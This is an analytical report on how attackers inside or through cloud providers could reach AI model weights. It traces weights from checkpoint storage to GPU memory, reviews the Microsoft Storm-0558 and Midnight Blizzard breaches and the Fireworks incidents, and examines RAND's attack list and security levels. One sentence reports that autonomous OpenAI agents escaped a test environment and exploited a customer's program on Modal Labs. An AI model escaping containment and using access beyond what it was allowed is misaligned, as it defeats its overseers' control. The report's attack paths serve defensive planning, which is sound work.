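# Cloud Provider Breaches as a Route to AI Model Weights

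## Where weights sit on a rented cloud and who can reach them

The weights of an AI model are numbers set during training, hundreds of billions of them or more in the largest models. They are stored as ordinary files. Anyone who copies the files and has enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer's knowledge, and can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it. Theft is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a finished model can produce about 750 words for less than half a cent.

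Most leading developers rent the computers that hold their model weights from a cloud provider, a company that owns and operates data centres and rents out capacity in them. Google is an exception because it is both a developer and a cloud provider. The largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and smaller ones that rent out mainly AI chips are called neoclouds. A cloud provider's customer is called a tenant.

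When a developer keeps its weights on a rented cloud, a thief can reach them through the provider as well as through the developer, its staff or its passwords, so even a developer with excellent security can lose its weights. Here, a "provider-side attacker" is anyone who acts from within the provider's systems or premises, whether an outside intruder, a rogue employee or the provider itself. How much such an attacker could read depends on where the weights are at the time.

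### From checkpoint to GPU memory

A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. This is in line with RAND's working assumption that frontier models, the most capable of their time, run to terabytes. During training, the developer's software regularly saves a checkpoint to the provider's storage so that work can resume after a crash. The checkpoint also holds the running averages that the training procedure uses to adjust each weight. With common settings, it takes up about twelve bytes per weight, or twelve terabytes in total, most of which a thief could discard and still have the model.

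The hyperscalers encrypt stored data by default, using a key that the provider creates and keeps. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but the provider's storage service decrypts the file for any request that carries valid permission, and a provider-side attacker may be able to produce such a request. A tenant can instead create a key in the provider's key-management service and decide which accounts may use it. The tenant can then log the key's use and disable the key. However, the key is still stored on equipment that the provider runs, and the decrypted data still passes through the provider's storage service.

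The provider can read a stored checkpoint unless the tenant encrypts it before uploading it and keeps the key somewhere else. Such encryption works well for an archive but less well for a model in use, because the tenant has to bring the key to a rented machine to load the weights, and whoever controls that machine can then try to steal the key or the decrypted copy.

Next the weights travel from storage to servers with GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. This connection is normally encrypted with TLS, which also protects web traffic. Both ends of the connection hold the keys, and one end is the provider's storage service, so TLS protects the weights from an eavesdropper on the cable but not from an attacker inside the service. Within a cluster, GPUs in different servers commonly exchange data without encryption, over networks built for speed that let one machine read or write another's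 memory directly. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting weights in GPU memory, notes that the provider operates the switches on these networks and that several customers' traffic may pass through the same switches.

In the last step, the weights move from the server's main memory to the GPU's own memory over a connection called PCIe. Ordinary deployments don't encrypt this traffic either. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, Hermes, in which a passive listener on the connection rebuilt a neural network without loss.

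The weights are unencrypted once they are in GPU memory, so reading them there requires no key. Serving software loads them when it starts and leaves them there because the chip reads them again each time it computes an output, and decrypting them every time would be too slow. Confidential computing, hardware that shields a workload from the machine's operator, restricts who may read GPU memory on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips but does not encrypt its contents. Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without confidential computing.

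Nobody disputes that the weights sit in memory as plaintext, which the tenant's own software must be able to read. Whoever controls the software beneath the tenant's machine may be able to read them too, as may a technician who attaches probes to the server. In some shared clusters, a neighbouring tenant's GPU may also have a path to them. Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker could make sense of two terabytes of raw memory without a map of what lies where, because the standard serving programs put weights in large unbroken blocks and read them in a predictable order, which reveals the model's structure. They are proposing a defence that scrambles this layout, so they have some reason to stress the danger, and the attacks they cite are research demonstrations rather than crimes.

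### Why inference multiplies the copies

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, often creates more places to defend than training does. Training tends to happen in a few tightly managed clusters, but a model on sale has to be online all the time, near its users, and on whatever chips the developer can get, so it often runs at several sites and sometimes with several providers.

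Each running copy of a model also contains all of its weights. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, so the hypothetical two-terabyte model needs at least two such servers to run. A service that runs it on 500 pairs of servers keeps 500 full sets of weights in plaintext, in addition to the files the servers load them from.

Jain and colleagues also argue that weights in training change constantly, while an inference copy stays the same for long periods, so an attacker who captures it in fragments can piece them together later. That seems right for weights in memory. The constant changes give less protection in storage, because a checkpoint is also a fixed file, and one from the last days of training may be nearly as good as the released model.

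### The layers underneath

Most of the systems that handle the weights along this path belong to someone other than the developer. The table lists them from the building up, for a tenant that rents virtual machines.

| Layer | What it is | Who runs it | What control of it could give a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Buildings, racks, cables, disks | The provider, or its landlord | A chance to tap a server's wiring or remove parts |
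| Firmware | Software built into boards and chips, including the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that can control a server even when it is switched off | The provider | Control from below the operating system, which may survive a reinstallation |
| Hypervisor | Software that divides one physical machine into separate virtual machines | The provider | The main memory of the virtual machines on that server |
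| Control plane | Software that creates, configures and grants access to tenants' machines and storage | The provider | Copies of disks, or new access rules |
| Identity system | Software that checks who is asking and issues access tokens | The provider runs it; the tenant decides which of its own people may do what | Requests that look legitimate to every other layer |
| Tenant software | Operating system, serving programs, passwords, access settings | The tenant | Whatever the tenant's own account can read |

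The layers of the stack differ in how much they cover. Firmware and hypervisors belong to particular servers, so an intruder who breaks one hypervisor reaches the tenants on one machine. The control plane and the identity system cover a whole region or the whole company. An intruder who has a signing key, which the identity system uses to sign its tokens, may be able to forge access to many customers' accounts at once, as the group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did with email accounts in 2023.

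Cloud providers say they share responsibility for security with their customers. Amazon describes the provider as responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on what the customer rents. On a bare-metal server, which is a whole physical machine, the customer installs the operating system and there may be no hypervisor from the provider, but the provider still controls the building and usually the firmware. With virtual machines, the provider also runs the hypervisor. With a managed model service such as Amazon's Bedrock, the provider also runs the serving software, so a developer that offers its model there has given the provider a working copy.

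A dedicated cluster is a set of machines reserved for one tenant, so no other customers share them, but the cloud provider still owns the hardware and usually operates it.

Shared responsibility divides security work between the cloud provider and the tenant, but the tenant's weights can still be stolen if the provider does its part badly. The tenant can choose strong passwords, set narrow permissions and hold its own keys, but it cannot patch the provider's hypervisor or inspect its identity system.

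### Provider breach or customer breach

News stories use "cloud breach" for two different events. In a provider compromise, the attacker gains control of something the provider is responsible for securing. In a customer compromise, which is the customer's responsibility to prevent, the provider's layers work as designed but let the attacker in because the customer lost a password or left a gap in its own settings or code.

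Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, was breached twice in October 2026. In the first breach, somebody used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Neither the company nor the press has blamed an outside cloud provider for that breach. The second began on 23 October, when criminals attacked an outside provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The company's notice, quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), says the intruders used the provider the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload there, which exposed more customer data.

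In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment exploited a flaw in a program that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a cloud platform for AI work. The flaw gave them access, much as a lost password would have. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that the company's own systems had no flaw, but outsiders have little means of checking this.

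Whether an incident is called a provider compromise also depends on which company is describing it. Notion, which makes productivity software, used Fireworks to analyse how its customers use AI, and some of those customers' chat transcripts were in the exposed data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) stresses that nobody had breached Notion's systems. For Notion, both October incidents were provider compromises, including the one that began with Fireworks' own credentials. A developer that puts weights on a platform like Fireworks depends on the platform, its cloud provider, and anyone that provider rents from.

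### The public record on stolen weights

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025. Their *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries.

RAND had counted differently in 2024, reporting at least one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two statements are compatible if theft means a break-in. In 2023, Meta gave its model to outside researchers, and a copy got onto the open internet. When a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024, its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak involved a breach at a cloud provider.

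The Fireworks case is the closest example from 2026. Claims Journal reported that the company's investigation found the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same notice, explicitly lists unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers among the data intruders accessed, but does not tie them to either incident. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" in connection with the second breach, but that phrase is too vague to establish whether weights were included.

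So intruders did reach some weights, but that does not prove they copied them, and nothing suggests that these were frontier models. They were more likely customers' half-finished adaptations of models whose weights are already public. The only report that links the weights to a particular incident links them to the misused credentials, so the case is poor evidence that a breach at an underlying cloud provider has ever exposed weights. The distinction between Fireworks and the underlying cloud may not matter much to the customers whose models these were, since Fireworks was their provider. The intruders do not seem to have been after weights. Fireworks linked the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it.

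IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, on an industrial scale. The headline called it stealing, but extraction in this sense usually means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The weights stay where they are, and the attacker needs an account rather than a way into a data centre.

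It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of known cases should be. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice the theft, and one that does may choose not to disclose it. Bengio and colleagues write that security varies considerably between companies, and that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders while others have made no public commitment. They also cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

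## What intruders gained in the Microsoft breaches of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 a Chinese espionage group, Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into Microsoft's systems and read the email of US officials. That November a Russian espionage group, Midnight Blizzard, broke into Microsoft and then read its executives' email. It later used passwords and keys from those emails to get further into the company.

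There is no public evidence that either group accessed model weights. But Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud provider throughout this period, so the two breaches are a reasonable test of how much more access an intruder inside a hyperscaler would need to reach a tenant's weights.

### The key that should have expired

When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, the identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that names the user, and signs it with a private key. Email and other applications then check the signature against public keys that Microsoft publishes, instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the private key can forge another user's token on their own computer, and neither a strong password nor a second login step will keep them out.

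The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account of what Storm-0558 did with such a key. The Board, a panel of government officials and private security experts, spoke to 20 organisations, including Microsoft, which cooperated fully.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Providers replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts, but its staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing them. No system warned anyone that the active keys were getting old. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the key's certificate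 expired on 4 April 2021 but that Microsoft's applications still trusted the key more than two years later.

A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also opened business ones. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in one combined list for applications that serve both kinds of customer. The code it gave developers for checking signatures confirmed that a key on the list had signed a token, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. When Microsoft's email developers switched to the combined list in 2022, they assumed that the code did both checks and didn't add the missing one.

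The key and this flaw together let Storm-0558 get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. Those affected included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

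### A customer noticed first

The State Department found the intrusion using a log that most customers didn't have. Exchange Online can record each time a program opens items in a mailbox, but in 2023 Microsoft supplied that record only with a premium licence, which the department had bought. Its analysts had also written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening each mailbox with the usual ones.

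The alert went off on 16 June 2023, a day after the department first noticed unusual activity. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected somebody's device. Acting on Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, but the effort turned out to be useless. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June and discovered on 26 June that someone was forging tokens with it.

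Other victims had trouble working out what they had lost. Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the intruders had entered the department's mailboxes on 21 June, but logs that Microsoft supplied later showed they first got in on 6 June. Commerce had no premium licence at the time, so Microsoft had not collected detailed records and could only start collecting them from then on.

### A theft that Microsoft could not explain

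Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 had got the key, ranging from an insider who copied it at its creation to an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company announced a probable answer. The consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021, and an error had left the key in the crash dump, a saved copy of the failed program's memory. To debug the crash, staff then moved the file to a less protected network where Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it no longer had logs that could show the theft.

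Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. In the correction, Microsoft kept its broader theory that the key had left the signing system through "operational errors" and that the group had then accessed the key through the engineer's account.

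Storm-0558 did break into the engineer's account. The engineer worked at Affirmed Networks, a networking company that Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had already compromised the engineer's device. After Microsoft gave the engineer company credentials, the group captured a resulting token and used it to enter the corporate network between April and August 2021. There it looked for documents on identity systems and on how Microsoft manages Azure, its cloud. This is the only other Storm-0558 intrusion Microsoft knows of, which is the main reason for connecting it with the key, but the company has no direct evidence of a link.

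For a tenant with something more valuable than email, the unexplained theft of the key is more worrying than the number of mailboxes compromised. Microsoft could cancel the key, but it couldn't be sure it had closed the route used to steal it. The Cyber Safety Review Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", partly because other large providers already had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google had linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies in which the intruders studied how their targets handled login keys. The other providers had since redesigned their identity systems with that kind of attack in mind.

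### Midnight Blizzard and the test account

In late November 2023, Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, began trying common passwords on a limited number of Microsoft accounts. To avoid attention, it made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections. One password worked on an old test account that had no multifactor authentication, a second login step that would probably have stopped the intrusion.

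Through the test account, the group reached an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, as Microsoft explained in a technical post that January. Applications on Microsoft's identity system can hold permissions separate from those of any user. The group created several new applications, made a new user account to approve them, and used the test application to give the new applications a role that allows access to mailboxes. According to Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, the test application must therefore have been able to grant permissions to other applications, which is far more access than a test application needs.

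The group copied emails and attachments from what Microsoft called a very small percentage of corporate accounts, which belonged to senior executives and to staff in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. At first the intruders seem to have wanted to find out what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024. It reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that their access to the mailboxes ended on about 13 January, some seven weeks after the attack began.

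On 19 January Microsoft (2024) announced that it had no evidence of access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems". On 8 March, however, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had reached some source code repositories and internal systems, and was using information from the stolen emails "to gain, or attempt to gain, unauthorized access". In an amended filing the same day, Microsoft warned that further unauthorised access might occur. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024) reported that the company was still trying to evict the intruders.

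In its March announcement, Microsoft also said it had found no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosts had been compromised. This reassurance was narrower than the one in January, and did not repeat the statement about AI systems. The omission is weak grounds for suspicion, since a company may drop a phrase for many reasons. But a training cluster or a store of checkpoints isn't obviously a "customer-facing system", so a developer could not have relied on the March wording to cover its weights.

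Some of the stolen secrets belonged to customers, who had emailed them to Microsoft. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, described the theft of federal agencies' correspondence as a "grave and unacceptable risk". The directive required the affected agencies to work out what the emails contained, reset any exposed credentials and search their login records for signs of misuse.

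### From a token to a tenant's weights

Both groups got much further than they should have, but email and source code are not weights. To reach weights in a tenant's storage or on its GPU machines with a forged token or a stolen secret, all of the following would have to hold:

1. The intruder obtains a key or secret that still works.
2. The systems that guard storage or virtual machines accept it.
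3. The account it opens has permission to read the weights, or to change who can.
4. No other barrier stops the intruder, such as a network restriction or encryption with a key kept elsewhere.
5. The intruder copies out terabytes of data before anyone intervenes.

**Working credentials.** The record supports this premise fully. Storm-0558 had a signing key, and Midnight Blizzard had secrets that opened internal systems.

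**Acceptance by storage or machines.** The case that storage or machines would have accepted Storm-0558's key is much weaker. The group had a consumer key, which business email accepted by mistake. Azure's storage service would have had to make a similar mistake or accept consumer accounts by design. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key could have worked on other applications, both Microsoft's and other companies', that did either.

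Wiz found that the exposed applications were those on the newer version of Microsoft's sign-in protocol that allowed personal accounts, along with some wrongly configured business applications. Applications that served a single organisation were safe, as were those on the older version. Among Microsoft's products, Wiz lists Outlook, SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, but not Azure's storage service or the control plane that manages virtual machines. Microsoft responded that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild", according to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*.

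This key therefore did not give access to all of Azure, but it might have offered an indirect route to a developer's checkpoints. Suppose a developer had built its own web page for managing training jobs and let people sign in with any Microsoft account. If the page failed to check what kind of key had signed a token, Storm-0558 could have signed in as a member of staff and used whatever access the page had to the checkpoints. Nobody has reported such a case, and a careful developer would not have built the page that way.

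A more powerful key or a different flaw could have given intruders more access. According to Wiz, a stolen key from an identity provider can give immediate access to "any email box, file service or cloud account". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability* reports that a later flaw in Microsoft's identity system could have let an intruder control other tenants' Azure workloads and stored secrets.

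Midnight Blizzard had two possible ways to get this far. One was through Microsoft's production environment, where the company runs its services. Microsoft separates this from the corporate network, where employees read their email, and staff need dedicated accounts, special workstations and hardware login devices to enter production. There is no public evidence that the group got in. The separation isn't perfect, though. If Microsoft's leading theory about the 2016 key is right, staff accidentally moved the key from production to the corporate network.

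The other route was shorter because Midnight Blizzard would not have needed to enter Microsoft's production systems. If a developer had emailed Microsoft's support staff a password for its storage, the group could have used that password directly. CISA wrote that the group was using customers' credentials "to gain, or attempt to gain" access to their systems, which leaves open whether any attempt succeeded. This route requires the fewest further assumptions of any from these two breaches to a tenant's weights. It is also the easiest for a developer to close, by never sending a secret in a support request.

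**Permission.** The breaches of 2023 and 2024 offer little evidence about what an intruder can do once Azure has accepted a login. Microsoft's *Storm-2949 turned compromised identity into cloud-wide breach* (2026) offers more, in its account of a later attack on one of the company's customers. The intruders most likely posed as technical support and talked employees into approving login prompts, so this was a customer compromise in the terms used earlier. But Azure would treat a well-forged token just as it treated these stolen logins, so what the intruders did next is a fair guide to what a forger could do.

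Some of the stolen accounts had powerful roles in the company's Azure systems. Within four minutes, the intruders had changed the access settings on a store of secrets and read dozens of them. They also obtained keys to several storage accounts and downloaded large amounts of data from them over several days. They created an administrator account on one virtual machine and ran commands on others. An intruder who did the same on a GPU server could copy any weights the server could load.

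Other attempts failed because the accounts lacked permission. The intruders couldn't add their own credentials to one application, and the identity attached to a virtual machine wasn't allowed to read the store of secrets. A developer that lets very few accounts read its weights would therefore stop many intruders with stolen logins, such as Storm-2949, which was limited to the employees it could fool. The developer would get less protection against someone with a signing key, who can impersonate anyone whose account the key covers and would choose an account with access to the weights.

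In the Storm-2949 case, the storage accounts had network restrictions, but the intruders used their stolen permissions to allow access from their own IP addresses. Network rules that a tenant sets through the control plane give little protection against someone who controls an administrator's account there. Encrypting data before upload and keeping the key outside the cloud gives better protection, but only for stored copies.

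**Copying.** The three cases don't show whether an intruder could remove a frontier model unnoticed. If the State Department's 60,000 emails averaged 100 kilobytes each, they totaled about six gigabytes, or 0.3% of the size of the hypothetical two-terabyte model. Microsoft doesn't say how much data Storm-2949 took. That download went on for days, which is discouraging, but a company that stores ordinary business data may not monitor its outgoing traffic as closely as an AI developer should.

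To reach model weights, the intruders in the two earlier breaches would have needed storage or virtual machines to accept their credentials, and no public evidence shows that this happened. The strength of this conclusion depends on the logs. Microsoft had good reason for its confidence that Storm-0558 had entered only email. After Microsoft cancelled the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any token with that signature had to be forged, and investigators could search for such tokens. They also obtained the software that the group used to sign tokens.

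The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before 15 May 2023, the earliest date Microsoft had published. According to Wiz, most owners of other applications didn't record which key had signed a token, so they could not check whether the stolen key had been used against them. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 limited its targets to avoid detection. The group wanted diplomats' email, so its leaving storage alone is weak evidence of what a thief looking for model weights would have tried.

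### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft made its first repairs within weeks of the State Department's call. It cancelled the stolen key, replaced its other signing keys, fixed the code that had let consumer keys open business mail, and improved monitoring of its identity systems.

In November 2023, Microsoft announced a company-wide programme called the Secure Future Initiative. Later that month, Midnight Blizzard got into a Microsoft test account by guessing its password. By April 2025, the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to work on the programme for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

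The latest progress report came out in July 2026. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Several of the figures in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a summary of the same report, concern the weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard used:

| Weakness in the Midnight Blizzard case | Microsoft's figure for July 2026 |
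|---|---|
| The test account had no multifactor authentication | A form that resists phishing protects 99.97% of pairings of a user and a device |
| An old test application still had access to corporate systems | Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications |
| Access in a test environment led into the corporate one | "Cross-boundary credential isolation" is at 98.7% |

These are large improvements if the figures are right, but the percentages are hard to interpret. An intruder needs only one gap, and if Microsoft had 300,000 pairings of users and devices, 0.03% of them would be 90. The figures can also only cover accounts and applications that Microsoft knows about, and the trouble in 2023 began with old ones that nobody was looking after. None of the summary's headline numbers measures the age or storage of signing keys, the weakness that mattered most in the Storm-0558 case.

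Outsiders have given the programme mixed reviews. Rob Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to remove outdated technology and improve basic security. His praise carries some weight because he had sat on the Board that harshly criticised the company.

Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, an article on a technology news site, describes the company as sincere but rejects its claim to the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because Microsoft had not halted work on its main products as it did for a security campaign in 2002. The Board had similarly urged Microsoft's leaders to consider putting security work ahead of new cloud features until there were substantial improvements. Both comments date from 2024, before the July 2026 figures, which Microsoft compiled itself.

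## Finding the cloud provider in lists of weight-theft attacks

A developer planning its defences can check them against a published list of attacks. The main list for model weights is in RAND's 2024 report, which describes 38 ways to steal them. The report cites breaches of cloud providers, including the one by Storm-0558, but its list has no separate entry for the provider. A developer could therefore work through all 38 attacks without considering what an intruder inside its cloud provider could reach.

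### Building the list of 38 attacks

RAND calls each technique an attack vector. Its researchers gathered candidates from published sources and from interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They kept a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a real system. They also kept it if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened but that the evidence wasn't public.

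The 38 vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which covers bribing, threatening or planting people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses these categories and explains that some group attacks by target, some by method and some by the access required. No category groups attacks by who operates the attacked system, so attacks on a cloud provider fall into several categories.

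Experts then estimated how likely five grades of attacker were to succeed with each vector. RAND labels the grades OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity":

- OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3 is a team of ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider.
- OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state hacking group or intelligence agency, with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million.
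- OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

Each score from 1 to 5 covers a 20-percentage-point range in the chance of success. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means a chance above 80%.

### Where attacks on the provider appear

Storm-0558 is listed under supply chain attacks, as an example of the vector "Services and equipment the organization uses". So is ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud that made it possible to take over customers' accounts. The same vector covers printers, USB devices, office chat software and the wiring in the walls. Another example is the theft of financial data on 110 million Target customers by intruders who got into the retailer's network through the heating and air-conditioning system.

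Other attacks on a provider fit elsewhere. The table shows the most relevant vectors, with RAND's scores for the three strongest grades of attacker.

| Vector | How an attack on the provider fits | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | Storm-0558 and ChaosDB are among the examples | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to secret material undermining a protocol | A thief takes a signing key that belongs to someone other than the victim | 2 | 2 | 3 |
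| Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | In the SolarWinds breach, which spread through a software supplier, intruders forged Microsoft cloud tokens | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | Shared hardware leaks traces of one cloud customer's work to another | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | An intruder or a maintenance worker reaches the servers | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vendors with access to information | Hackers break into a supplier that can see the developer's data | 2 | 3 | 4 |

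This scattering makes the scores hard to use. Storm-0558's stolen key closely matches the definition of "secret material", which includes a key that undermines a platform even if the key doesn't belong to the victim. RAND scores that vector 2 for a standard state operation, meaning a 20–40% chance of success. But it lists the incident under services and equipment, which it scores 5 for the same attacker. A developer looking up the risk of a stolen provider key could therefore justify a figure of 30% or 90%.

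Some provider-side attackers have no obvious place in RAND's list. RAND describes bribery and extortion mainly as threats to the developer's own employees, so it is unclear where a bribed technician at the provider belongs. The provider itself might also cooperate with a thief. RAND comes closest to covering this when it notes that governments may have secret agreements with suppliers or may force them to undermine their customers' security.

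The provider's premises matter too, because some of the attacks are physical. RAND's example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a data centre in Chicago, where the attackers overpowered a guard and stole servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND's example of a military takeover is from Myanmar, where soldiers entered data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup.

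RAND organised the list this way because it was writing for AI developers and concentrated on measures they could take themselves. But developers can take some measures against a provider breach, such as renting whole machines or choosing another provider, and they are more likely to consider them if the provider has its own entry on the list.

### What each security level requires of a cloud

RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop the attacker grade with the same number. RAND first placed each defence in the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for the attack it counters, then adjusted the results with the experts. The levels contain much more about cloud hosting than the list does, and the conditions get stricter as the attackers get stronger.

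At SL1, RAND treats cloud hosting as an advantage. It expects weights to be mainly in standard cloud providers' data centres, which have guards, and notes that organisations gain various protections simply by using modern platforms.

SL2 requires guarded data centres that admit only authorised people, and RAND states that standard cloud providers' data centres qualify. The developer must also encrypt stored weights, keep the keys in a key-management system and have its security team review new suppliers. The encryption rule allows the developer to use the provider's own key service, so an intruder who can forge valid requests could still read the weights of a developer that complies. This gap is partly understandable because SL2 covers only opportunistic attackers, and RAND warns that insiders remain one of the biggest risks at that level.

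SL3 is the first level at which an ordinary cloud account is not enough. The cloud network must be dedicated to sensitive data, and RAND gives the example of AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud built for government work. No other organisation may share the machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys. These rules protect a developer well against the provider's other customers, but less well against an intruder in the provider's own systems, because the provider still runs the network and the machines.

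Another SL3 rule, which applies more directly to the provider, requires the developer to confirm that any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material is as secure as the developer itself. A cloud provider is such a supplier, but the developer can confirm only what the provider lets it examine.

RAND's SL3 also bars third-party services from having access to the weights. Taken literally, this would exclude any cloud whose operator controls the hypervisor. Since SL3 allows cloud hosting, the rule presumably applies to outside software and contractors but not to the host. RAND also limits how many people may work with the weights, including a cap of 20 on those able to copy them, but it doesn't mention the provider's administrators. A developer that counts only its own staff may report 20 people when the true number is higher.

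At SL4, weights must be kept in setups physically separate from the outside world, except for a few closely defined connections. RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot meet this requirement, though "a more boutique service" might. The developer's hardware would need at least its own room, because the weights must not share a room with devices that could eavesdrop on them.

SL4 also bars third parties from the protected setup, and again it is unclear whether the provider counts as one. Somebody has to replace GPUs when they fail. If the provider's technicians are third parties, the developer has to send its own people into the provider's building. If they aren't, the developer should vet them as it vets its own staff.

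Confidential computing enters at SL4 too, "when available". RAND attaches three conditions to it:

1. The protected area of the chip must resist physical attack.
2. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in that area and never leave it.
3. The area may run only signed code that auditors have checked in advance, and that code may output only the model's responses.

This is the SL4 rule that matters most against a provider-side attacker, because most of the others limit who can get near the machine or how much data can leave it. But in 2024, the versions available for GPUs didn't meet the first condition.

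RAND doesn't discuss cloud hosting in its SL5 requirements. The weights must be either on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-resistant devices that can run the model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device. Any hardware that the developer doesn't build itself must come from an exceptionally reliable source, such as a supplier on a short list from the national security community. Under these rules, a developer could perhaps still rent a building, but it could use little of what people normally mean by cloud service.

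The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2, where standard cloud service is acceptable, but disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's doubts about standard clouds at SL4 are therefore an informed judgement that deserves weight, but not a settled finding.

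### Why the scores don't measure a hyperscaler's security

The feasibility scores are even less suitable for judging a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, because RAND asked the experts to imagine a victim with the security of an average technology company, roughly SL1. The exception was that, for a vector aimed at a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the victim had that defence.

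The score for services and equipment is especially easy to misread, because the attacker needs only one weak supplier. Suppose a developer has 50 suppliers that could each give an attacker a way in, and the attacker has an independent 3% chance of compromising each one. The chance of compromising at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%, which corresponds to a score of 4, even though the chance of getting in through the cloud provider is only 3%.

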